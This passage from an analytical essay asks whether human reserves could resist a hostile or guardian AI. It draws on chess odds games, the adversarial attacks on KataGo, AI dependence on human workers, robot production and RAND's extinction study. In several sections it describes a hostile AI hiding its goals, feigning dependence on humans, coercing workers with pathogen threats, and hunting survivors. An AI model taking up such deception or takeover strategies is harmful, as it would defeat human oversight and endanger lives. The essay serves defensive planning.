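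Leela did much better in faster games. Playing without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, who had an average rating of 2714 and about three minutes each, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above its Jerusalem result. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so most of the difference came from the extra time people had in Jerusalem to find precise replies. Chess players usually estimate that this much extra time is worth about 500 points, so time may matter slightly more in odds games than in ordinary ones.

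With the long time limit, the Jerusalem report estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela if Leela played without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even if it played without a knight. By that estimate, the best human players would still beat it in slow games if it gave up a knight, but they may not keep that lead. In *at classical time control(assume for the discussion 90+30)*, Blass (2025) wrote in October that members of the Leela team expected it eventually to beat top players in slow games without a rook. He thought most chess players considered this impossible even if it gave up only a knight. Experts have repeatedly underestimated these programs, which is a reason to be less confident that a reserve is big enough.

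In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, with three minutes each. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute to the player's original three. Even then, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said his earlier practice against the queenless version had helped.

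Ratings from different sites and speeds are hard to compare. Leela's performance in the slower part of that challenge was about 2582 on the official blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. Kaufman's figure of 3050 for rook odds in blitz therefore differs from the 2400 from Jerusalem partly because people had more time in Jerusalem and partly because the ratings use different scales.

These results suggest that a reserve could help by slowing a conflict as well as by adding equipment. For example, if crews disconnect the grid's remote controls, the AI may have to send machines to each substation, and people might have hours to respond instead of seconds. But Leela used only a second or two per move in the Lichess challenge, however long people thought. A hostile AI would also have those hours, and it might think much faster.

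### A Go program that loses to a trick

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and each other's stones, and a weaker player can start with extra stones. AI beat two of the world's best players, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, in 2016 and 2017 in matches with no extra stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match in July 2026 against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

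In each game, Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, he also had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. He lost the first game badly. In the second, he opened with a long standard sequence that filled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points.

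The report adds that KataGo's reputation affects the people who play it. When it starts a fight or leaves a threatened group of stones alone, opponents assume it has already calculated the outcome. Opponents do best by avoiding fights and protecting their lead.

Other people had already beaten KataGo with no head start. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72 percent.

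The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary at ordinary Go.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A 97 percent score puts the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. If KataGo is 1,000 points above some amateur, the adversary should be 1,600 points above that amateur, who would have about one chance in 10,000 of winning, yet the amateur wins. Strength here is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a rival AI that has beaten a guardian stronger than people may still lose to people.

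Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, so knowing one weakness helped far more against this opponent than being the stronger player.

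But a program built by Wang and colleagues found the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it earlier. The program needed a copy of KataGo to practise against, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats. People might be able to study an older or open-source AI related to the hostile one, since the trick also works on several other Go programs. However, a hostile AI would probably change its methods after its first loss, so a reserve might be able to use such a trick only once.

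### Whether KataGo's defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training. That stopped the original adversary, but a modified version of the adversary, after further training, won 47 percent of games against a defended network from May 2023.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up study by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), tested three defences. The first was the developer's continuing programme. By December 2023, the defended network never lost to the original adversary. A new adversary beat it in 65 percent of games when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions, the figure was 27 percent, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI. The researchers also found a different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. They then beat a network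 from May 2024 in 56 percent of games at 65,536 positions per move.

For the second defence, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games at the higher setting. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4 percent when the defender examined 4,096, so the training had given some protection.

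The third defence tested whether the flaw came from KataGo's type of network. A comment quoted in *there are probably no superhuman go ais* suggests that this type of network had learned a simple local rule for judging groups of stones, which works in more than 99.9 percent of cases but fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program around a different type of network, a vision transformer, but an adversary still beat it in 78 percent of games, so the original type of network was not the sole cause.

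None of the three defences withstood a newly trained attacker, though they made attacks harder. This supports the hope that a superhuman AI will have blind spots, but it also weakens the case for relying on a friendly AI for defence, because a hostile AI could search for that AI's blind spots in the same way, probably with more computing power.

### From the board to a real conflict

Chess probably understates how much the more skilled side could do in a real conflict. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody can invent a new piece. titotal points out that a real conflict would allow secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. An AI might persuade a grid operator to change sides, for example, which has no equivalent in chess. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is a little closer to a real conflict because players can put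 captured pieces back on the board as their own.

In an odds game, both players also know when play begins. A reader of titotal's essay raised the familiar objection that a hostile AI would wait. By the time people knew they were in a conflict, it might already have taken away their material advantage.

People could begin with a far larger advantage than any chess handicap. titotal imagines that they catch a hostile AI early, while it still depends on human infrastructure and the world's armies are united against it. Its intelligence might not help much against a missile already heading for its servers. titotal doesn't claim to know how large an advantage people would need, but expects it to be much more than 30 percent in numbers, because generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. Another reader noted that strategy video games often give the computer many extra resources, and skilled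 people still beat it.

If a guardian AI turns hostile, people may have fewer resources as well as less skill, whereas in an odds game the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. The results from odds games are more encouraging for people facing a rival AI that has just lost most of its machines, or one caught before it could acquire many.

Elo arithmetic also shows why a small reserve could matter a lot in one conflict and hardly at all in another. Suppose, for illustration, that Elo ratings applied to real conflicts and that a reserve was worth 100 points to the human side.

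| Points by which people trail the AI | Chance of winning without the reserve | With the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 64 percent |
| 400 | 9 percent | 15 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 2,449 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 750,000 |

The same crews add 14 percentage points in an even contest and almost nothing in the last row.

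## Whether a hostile AI could do without human workers

A hostile AI might need people, because they run the power stations, repair the cooling pumps and make the chips that it runs on. If it still depends on them when it turns hostile, it would damage itself by killing them. That gives people an advantage that chess odds games don't measure, because a chess engine doesn't need its opponent.

### What keeps an AI running

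An AI runs on chips in data centres, and the chips stop without electricity. Batteries and diesel generators can cover a short outage, but the generators soon need more fuel. During a longer one, the data centre depends on power stations, and people deliver the stations' fuel, monitor their controls and repair the power lines. The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which pumps and fans must constantly remove. If the cooling stops, the chips overheat within minutes and shut down.

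Pumps and fans wear out, and storms bring down power lines. A technician with the right spare part can usually fix the damage, but the supply of spares is limited. Factories make new ones from metal, plastic and components that other factories supply.

The chips need replacing too. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years. New ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and the few firms that can do each step are scattered around the world. Miners dig up very pure quartz, factories turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines, which print tiny patterns with light, help turn the wafers into chips. The ships, lorries and roads that connect these places also need maintenance.

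An AI could not last an hour without cooling, but it might run for years without a chip factory. It could therefore take over the power and cooling first, use existing chips, and leave the mines until later. Its fuel would also last longer if homes and factories no longer used any.

### Ability and deployment

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Besides staying switched on, the AIs would eventually have to find new raw materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

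The definition of self-sufficiency requires the machines to be in place already. Suppose an AI could run a power station perfectly through robots, but people still do the work and the station has no robots. If everyone died tonight, the AI would have no robots to refuel the station tomorrow. Cotra would not count this AI as self-sufficient, although she allows that it might find a creative solution.

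She expects any such delay to be short. She thinks that once AIs can do every job involved in making AI, AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years. For a time, robots may do most of the work while nobody knows whether the remaining people are essential.

An AI could take over before it was self-sufficient, but it would have to be self-sufficient to keep going after killing everyone. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while people still did key physical jobs for them. An AI's dependence on workers is therefore a better reason to expect some people to survive than to expect people to win. Even a self-sufficient AI might keep some workers, because it could become self-sufficient well before production supremacy, the point at which human help starts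 to reduce output.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon self-sufficient AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

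Lee's pessimism comes partly from a forecast he got wrong. He visited a university where small robots made by the company Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He expects a similar delay for humanoid robots, with ten to twenty years between the first one that can do what a person can and the hundred-millionth.

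This is good evidence about robots that have to pay for themselves, but weaker evidence about a guardian's robots, which governments might buy for safety reasons even if the robots lost money.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software. If she is right, better software could suddenly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors, and a robot that dances well may still crush whatever it picks up. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a robot would need to learn about touch. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras.

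Hands may be the smaller obstacle. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions a company whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

Durability is harder to work around. A human body can work for decades, but a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A million robots would need 200,000 replacements a year if each lasted five years, but 52 million repairs a year if each broke down every week. Lee accepts that an AI could manage with such unreliable robots if it needed only a thousand, but he thinks it would need vastly more.

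They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do these jobs because chips are very profitable. She also expects AIs to get better at learning unfamiliar work from textbooks and by trial and error.

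Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate production of the thousands of obscure parts and materials that chip factories depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work. But trial and error is much safer while people are still there to keep everything else running. An AI that has killed everyone may have only one working machine of a particular kind, and could break it while learning to use it.

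Cotra also thinks an AI might bypass ordinary robots by directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find something, but he thinks this could take decades. He notes that engineers who can build an airliner still cannot build anything like a bird, which flies on very little energy and can land on a branch. If Cotra's biological route worked, people would get no warning from counting robots.

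### How many robots there are

Both of them would judge the route through ordinary robots by how many humanoids companies make and how well they hold up. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That is about twice the 2025 total, which Denain and Rivière put at roughly 16,000 and IDC (2026), another research firm, at over 18,000.

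Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

Few of these robots do anything that would keep a data centre running. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and data collection, and about 19 percent to serving and guiding customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots between them in six months. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September.

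However, Denain and Rivière find that production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. They warn that this growth started from a tiny base and is probably not typical. They expect production to be limited most by the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at the joint. The world makes enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

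They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. IDC forecasts only a little over 510,000 for 2030. Counterpoint projects just over 50,000 for 2026, so the number would have to double about every 14 months to reach IDC's figure. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that converted car factories might bring production to a billion robots within five years if the technology advances enough, though it could take much longer.

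A hostile AI would need people to build most of the humanoid robots that could replace human workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people working in them. An AI that attacked before those factories were running would lose the workers it needed to build the robots.

### Killing everyone might be suicide

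Yudkowsky once wrote that losing to a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger points out that if this happened today, the AI would have killed itself too, because without human workers the power grid would fail and nobody would make new chips.

A very capable AI might be able to learn all the jobs involved. But Heninger thinks it could not be confident of this until it had tried them, and that killing everyone first would mean risking its whole future on untested skills. Good robot hands would help but would not be enough on their own, since most people have good hands and cannot repair a turbine.

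An AI would find it hard to hide practice at running industry without human workers. People may be unable to tell whether it is lying about its goals, but they are much more likely to notice it making semiconductors or running its own power grid. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that people could attack such a project before the AI finished it.

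In the essay, an AI tries to avoid this by secretly gaining control of one country through human puppets. The AI spends about a year building robots and chip factories underground, then attacks the rest of the world with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones. Even according to the essay, this industry might have to become as big as the world economy and would be difficult to hide. A year also looks optimistic. If the AI began with 10,000 robots and needed 10 million, the number would have to double about every five weeks.

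Heninger's argument applies only to an AI that wants to survive and understands what it depends on. He notes that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI that overestimated its ability to repair machines might also kill people before discovering its mistake. The argument gives a careful AI a reason to wait until it can survive without human workers, but it would protect people from extinction only during that wait.

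### Rebuilding from scrap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the AI would need much less than a working industrial economy. In his thought experiment, everyone has died, and an AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is left on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots find another chip and solar panel to run a second copy of the AI, then build a third robot from scrap. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, data centres contain far more, and the robots can repair each other.

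Byrnes thinks simple robots could be enough. For about $20,000, students have built fingerless, remote-controlled robots that can cook a meal and vacuum a floor. It might be a long time before such robots could make chips, but the AI would be in no hurry. It could also use machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons, which are very slow but much easier to build than the best lithography machines in today's factories. An AI without competitors could make up for their slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouses with them, which no company would do.

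A critic in the same discussion replied that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. Byrnes had given his AI solar panels for this reason. Once the critic realised that the panels did not depend on the grid, they agreed that the AI could rebuild, slowly and painfully. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but Byrnes thinks a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and common parts.

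The scenario depends heavily on how much computing the AI needs. Byrnes expects a future superintelligence to need perhaps one chip for each human-equivalent mind. Suppose instead that a single copy needs 1,000 chips, that each chip draws 700 watts day and night, and that a solar panel averages 70 watts after accounting for nights and clouds. The first copy would then need 10,000 panels and many batteries, more than two robots could maintain. Heninger's argument is strong if the AI can only run in a huge data centre, but much weaker if it fits on a few chips.

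### Ten doublings

A hostile AI would probably start with more than two robots. Suppose it has 10,000 that can do useful work, and needs 10 million to replace the people it depends on. If the number doubles every $d$ years, growing from $N_0$ to $N_1$ takes

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{N_1}{N_0}\right)$$

years. Going from 10,000 to 10 million is a thousandfold increase, or almost exactly ten doublings. Starting from Byrnes's two robots takes about 22.

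| Time to double | From 10,000 robots to 10 million | From two robots to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Six months | 5 years | 11 years |
| One year | 10 years | 22 years |

At one doubling a year, Heninger's chips would wear out several years before the AI had its 10 million robots. At one doubling every three months, the AI would have the robots years before the chips wore out. But the estimate that chips last five to seven years may be too low. Byrnes expects chips to last for decades if robots keep them cool and free of dust, and solar cells to last about 30 years. An AI could also run a tenth of its chips at a time and store the rest. If stored chips did not age, chips that last six years in use could keep the AI running for sixty.

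Electricity is the more urgent problem. If the critic is right, an unattended grid would fail long before the fastest of these AIs had doubled its robots once. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would therefore have to secure its own power first, either with solar panels and batteries or with enough robots in the right power stations. That might take thousands of robots rather than millions. The AI might then be able to grow slowly for ten years, because nobody would be left to interrupt it.

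It is hard to say which row of the table is realistic. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The six-month doubling of humanoid production is faster, but human workers and a huge network of suppliers support it. Scavenging robots would have neither, although they would have a whole civilisation's scrap to work with. Building an industry from almost nothing can be slow even when money is plentiful. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War.

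Breakdowns could stop the growth altogether. If a robot builds $b$ others a year and lasts $L$ years, it builds $bL$ in its lifetime, and the population shrinks if $bL$ is below one. A robot that builds two others a year and lasts five years builds ten. If it wears out beyond repair after three months, it builds only half a robot on average, and the AI eventually runs out of robots. Lee's worry about elbow motors therefore matters even more after a catastrophe than before it, when factories can still supply new ones.

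### How many people the AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee does not dispute it. The two writers disagree about how far that number could fall before robots can do everything.

Cotra asked Lee to imagine people with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, but he doubts that a thousand people would be enough, because someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Even if robots did 99 percent of each job, people would have to be nearby for the rest. Lee is unsure whether the AI would need millions of people or hundreds of millions. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly everything,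 with only thousands of people filling the gaps.

The number of workers a hostile AI needs matters because a small workforce is much easier to get than a large one. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly work for such an AI, whether for money, out of fear of something worse, or because they want it to win, then a world of eight billion people has 800,000 willing workers. That is far more than enough for an AI that needs 1,000, even if everyone else refuses. If it needs 40 million, it has to deceive or coerce more than 39 million others.

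Volunteers may lack the right skills or live in the wrong places, which helps humanity as long as the AI needs experts. An AI that knows how to do every job and needs humans only for physical work has far more people to choose from.

A large workforce also makes secrecy harder. If each worker independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of discovering the truth and convincing others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent with 1,000 workers and over 99.9 percent with 100,000.

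Forty million people are only half a percent of the world's population, so an AI that needs them still has no direct reason to spare the other 99.5 percent. It does have indirect reasons, because other people provide its workers' food, medicine and clothes, and workers whose families it has killed may stop cooperating or sabotage what they are supposed to repair. But an AI could feed and guard its workforce without giving anyone a say in how the world is run. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also distinguishes needing human workers from leaving humans in control, since an AI without robots could rule by enslaving people.

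### Refusing together

Workers can use the AI's dependence on them only if they know they are working for it. A power station technician keeps hospitals, homes and data centres running, and may not know that one of those data centres belongs to a hostile AI. If the AI hires people through ordinary companies, a mechanic who repairs its pumps thinks it is just another customer. Heninger accepts that an AI might persuade or enslave the people with the skills it lacks, but he thinks this would be much harder than persuading a small, carefully chosen group, because the skilled people are spread across the world and might have little in common.

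Knowing may not be enough either. Suppose 100 technicians keep a data centre cool and the AI can manage with 30 of them. At least 71 have to refuse to work to shut it down. If only 60 refuse, it stays open and they lose their pay, or worse. A technician who expects only 50 others to refuse has a good reason to stay at work, even if all 100 would like the AI to fail. An AI that controls their phones can discourage them further by telling each one that the others have agreed to keep working.

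The AI can also reduce its need for workers. If 80 of its 100 technicians refuse to work, it might shut down half its computers and carry on with the 20 who are left. The strike would still weaken it, which might help a friendly AI or give people time to organise, but would not switch it off.

A human reserve could make it easier for workers to refuse to work for the AI. If the reserve can run hospitals on its own generators, technicians can stop work at a power station without killing patients. Its radios could let workers in different cities find out how many others have stopped work, and its food stores could feed them when the AI stops their wages. None of this requires the reserve to beat the AI in a fight, or the technicians to cut the AI's power deliberately.

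But an AI that expects a strike can prepare for one. It might train replacements or stockpile spare parts, and it could threaten to release a pathogen if the workers walk out. If it needs 40 million people and is willing to kill a few thousand to frighten the others, most of them may decide to go on working. The AI could not keep carrying out such threats indefinitely, because it would eventually run out of workers. People who understood this might hold out for longer, but they would have to trust that the AI understood it too.

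### When the guardian learns every job

A guardian would gradually reduce this leverage just by doing its job well. Part of that job is to protect the power grid, and robots that can repair a substation in a storm save lives. By watching the crews, the guardian would learn and preserve the unwritten knowledge that Lee thinks an AI might lack.

A guardian could test openly whether it can survive without people, just as it could run its laboratory experiments openly, which weakens Heninger's point that people would notice. A guardian against pandemics should prepare for one in which most power station workers are ill. The obvious plan is to have machines that can run the stations, deliver the fuel and make the spare parts without people, and the guardian would have to rehearse this plan to be sure it worked. Once the drills succeeded, the guardian would know that it could survive everyone's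 death.

People could keep some leverage by reserving certain jobs for themselves, such as making the reducers for robot joints or refuelling power stations. This would cost money and slow the guardian down, and in a real pandemic those jobs might go undone. It would also be hard to sustain, because each job would look like an expensive exception, and a country that automated it would gain an advantage over one that did not.

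Cotra wants researchers to map the whole process of making and running AI, and to track how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. To check such a map for a guardian, governments could send the workers at one power station home for a month and see whether the station stopped running. They would have to be careful about who ran the test, because a hostile guardian would want to look as if it still needed human workers.

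## Whether an attack could reach every group of people

An AI that no longer needed human workers would still have to find everyone to kill them all. People live in Arctic villages and on remote islands, and some submarine crews spend months at a time underwater. If a few such groups survived the attack, a human reserve might have saved lives even if it lost every fight.

### What RAND found

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether one would try. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to refute it by working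 out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not the collapse of society.

They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them, which is too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive.

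Vermeer and his colleagues could not rule out extinction by pathogens, but they could not determine whether it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An AI might produce an even deadlier disease, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

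Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what an AI would contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

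Vermeer thinks that in each scenario the AI would fail unless it had four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. It would need the last because it would have to deal with the survivors after society had collapsed. He calls causing extinction immensely challenging, but says it is plausible that someone could build an AI able to do it, perhaps unintentionally. A guardian that turned hostile would already have much of the control it needed, and much of the ability to win people's help while hiding its purpose.

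### One survivor in ten thousand

Vermeer's 800,000 survivors would be enough to fill a large city, but they would be scattered around the world. The table assumes that chance alone decides who survives out of 8.2 billion people.

| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Average number of survivors in a reserve of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 82 million | 30 |
| 99.99 percent | 820,000 | 0.3 |
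| 99.9999 percent | 8,200 | 0.003 |

In the middle row, a town of 20,000 has two survivors, and the chance that anyone in the reserve is still alive is about 26 percent. In the last row, the total number of survivors is still above Vermeer's few thousand, but a country of ten million people has only ten, who might never meet.

Isolation improves these odds, though training does not. A community that closes itself off in time also keeps its families, nurse and tools together. But it has to know when to close, and a hostile guardian could hide the first cases. The reserve's offline laboratories might detect them if someone brought in samples. Reservists could also take turns living in isolation. If a tenth of them were always isolated, 300 trained people would have a chance of escaping an outbreak that nobody had noticed.

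Planners would have to choose between keeping those people together and spreading them out. Three hundred people at one station could run a small hospital and a power plant, but one strike could kill them all. Ten groups of thirty would be harder to wipe out, though some of them would have no doctor or engineer.

### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that nothing would limit an advanced AI to the three methods in the study, and that RAND had tried to predict the plans of an AI much cleverer than its researchers. A reader answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic should offer a counterexample.

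The reply also criticized RAND for judging each method by whether it could kill everyone on its own. This is only partly fair, because although RAND gave separate verdicts on the three methods, the study also says, as quoted in The Sociable, that a capable attacker might realistically combine several. The study adds that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so even a viable group of survivors might later die out.

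The reply's best point is that an AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control this way could then cause extinction by any method and at any pace it chose.

Another objection to the reply was that it changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That defends the study, but it also limits what the study can show about backups. If RAND is right, an AI would find it very hard to kill the last few thousand people, but it might rule the world without trying to kill them.

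Being able to take its time would also help an AI that did want everyone dead. Suppose 200 groups of 100 people are hiding, and each search of the planet has an independent 98 percent chance of finding each remaining group. The first search would leave an average of four groups, or 400 people, which is well short of a few thousand. The chance that at least one group remains is 98 percent after that search, 8 percent after a second and below 0.2 percent after a third.

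The results of real searches would be correlated. If the AI's sensors missed a cave once, they might miss it every time, and a method that revealed one cave might reveal them all. Even so, a group would find it much harder to stay hidden for a century than for a month.

Takeover scenarios differ on whether the AI would search for survivors. In *AI 2027*, as quoted in Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), drones kill the few people left in bunkers and submarines. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), the AI instead confines the survivors to managed environments, where they have no control over anything that matters. Both are stories, so they show little beyond what their writers find plausible.

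### Survivors nobody hunts

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* raises a third possibility, that an AI could kill people in remote places as a side effect of expanding its industry. The AI might ignore these people because they pose no threat, at least until they start rebuilding civilisation. But it would also be expanding its industry, perhaps exponentially, and might cover the land with factories or heat the planet until nobody could live there. An industry can keep growing as long as it has matter and energy, unlike a nuclear explosion, which has a limited radius, or a pandemic, which runs out of people to infect.

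A rough calculation shows how quickly heat could become a problem. Civilisation uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, the time until its power use reached a fraction $f$ of the absorbed sunlight would be

$$T = \log_2\!\left(\frac{120{,}000\,f}{20}\right)$$

years. It would reach a tenth after a little over nine years, which would warm the planet by about 6°C even without knock-on effects such as melting ice. It would match the sunlight less than three and a half years later, and the warming would then be almost 50°C. People in a mountain valley might adapt to the first change and would have no time to adapt to the second.

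The calculation assumes the power comes from nuclear fuel or from sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they take up land. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which machines produce and buy most goods, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that does not affect machines builds up in some regions. Most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects, although nobody set out to kill them.

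RAND found that extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless someone intended it. Industrial growth could cause extinction without anyone intending it, so the difficulty of hunting down the last survivors offers little protection. Ten years of food in a reserve's shelter would only postpone death if the surface never became habitable again.

An AI could prevent these deaths at little loss to itself if it cared to. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough to keep people alive, though it might not save the Earth, since the AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. The preference might not be enough if the AI were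 impatient, or if several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down.

Given a takeover, the notes put the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25 percent, with industrial growth the largest cause. If people avoid extinction, the notes expect 35 percent of them to die anyway. The expected share of people killed is then

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

or about half. The author warns that these are low-effort guesses on a speculative subject. A commenter who accepted much of the reasoning gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even a little, which would make extinction much more likely.

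The notes also suggest that a less powerful AI might kill a larger share of people, because it would be less sure of taking or keeping control if they lived. People would have a better chance of defeating such an AI, but it would have more reason to kill them. A reserve that looks able to fight might add to that reason, while a few farming communities with medical supplies probably would not.

### From survival to recovery

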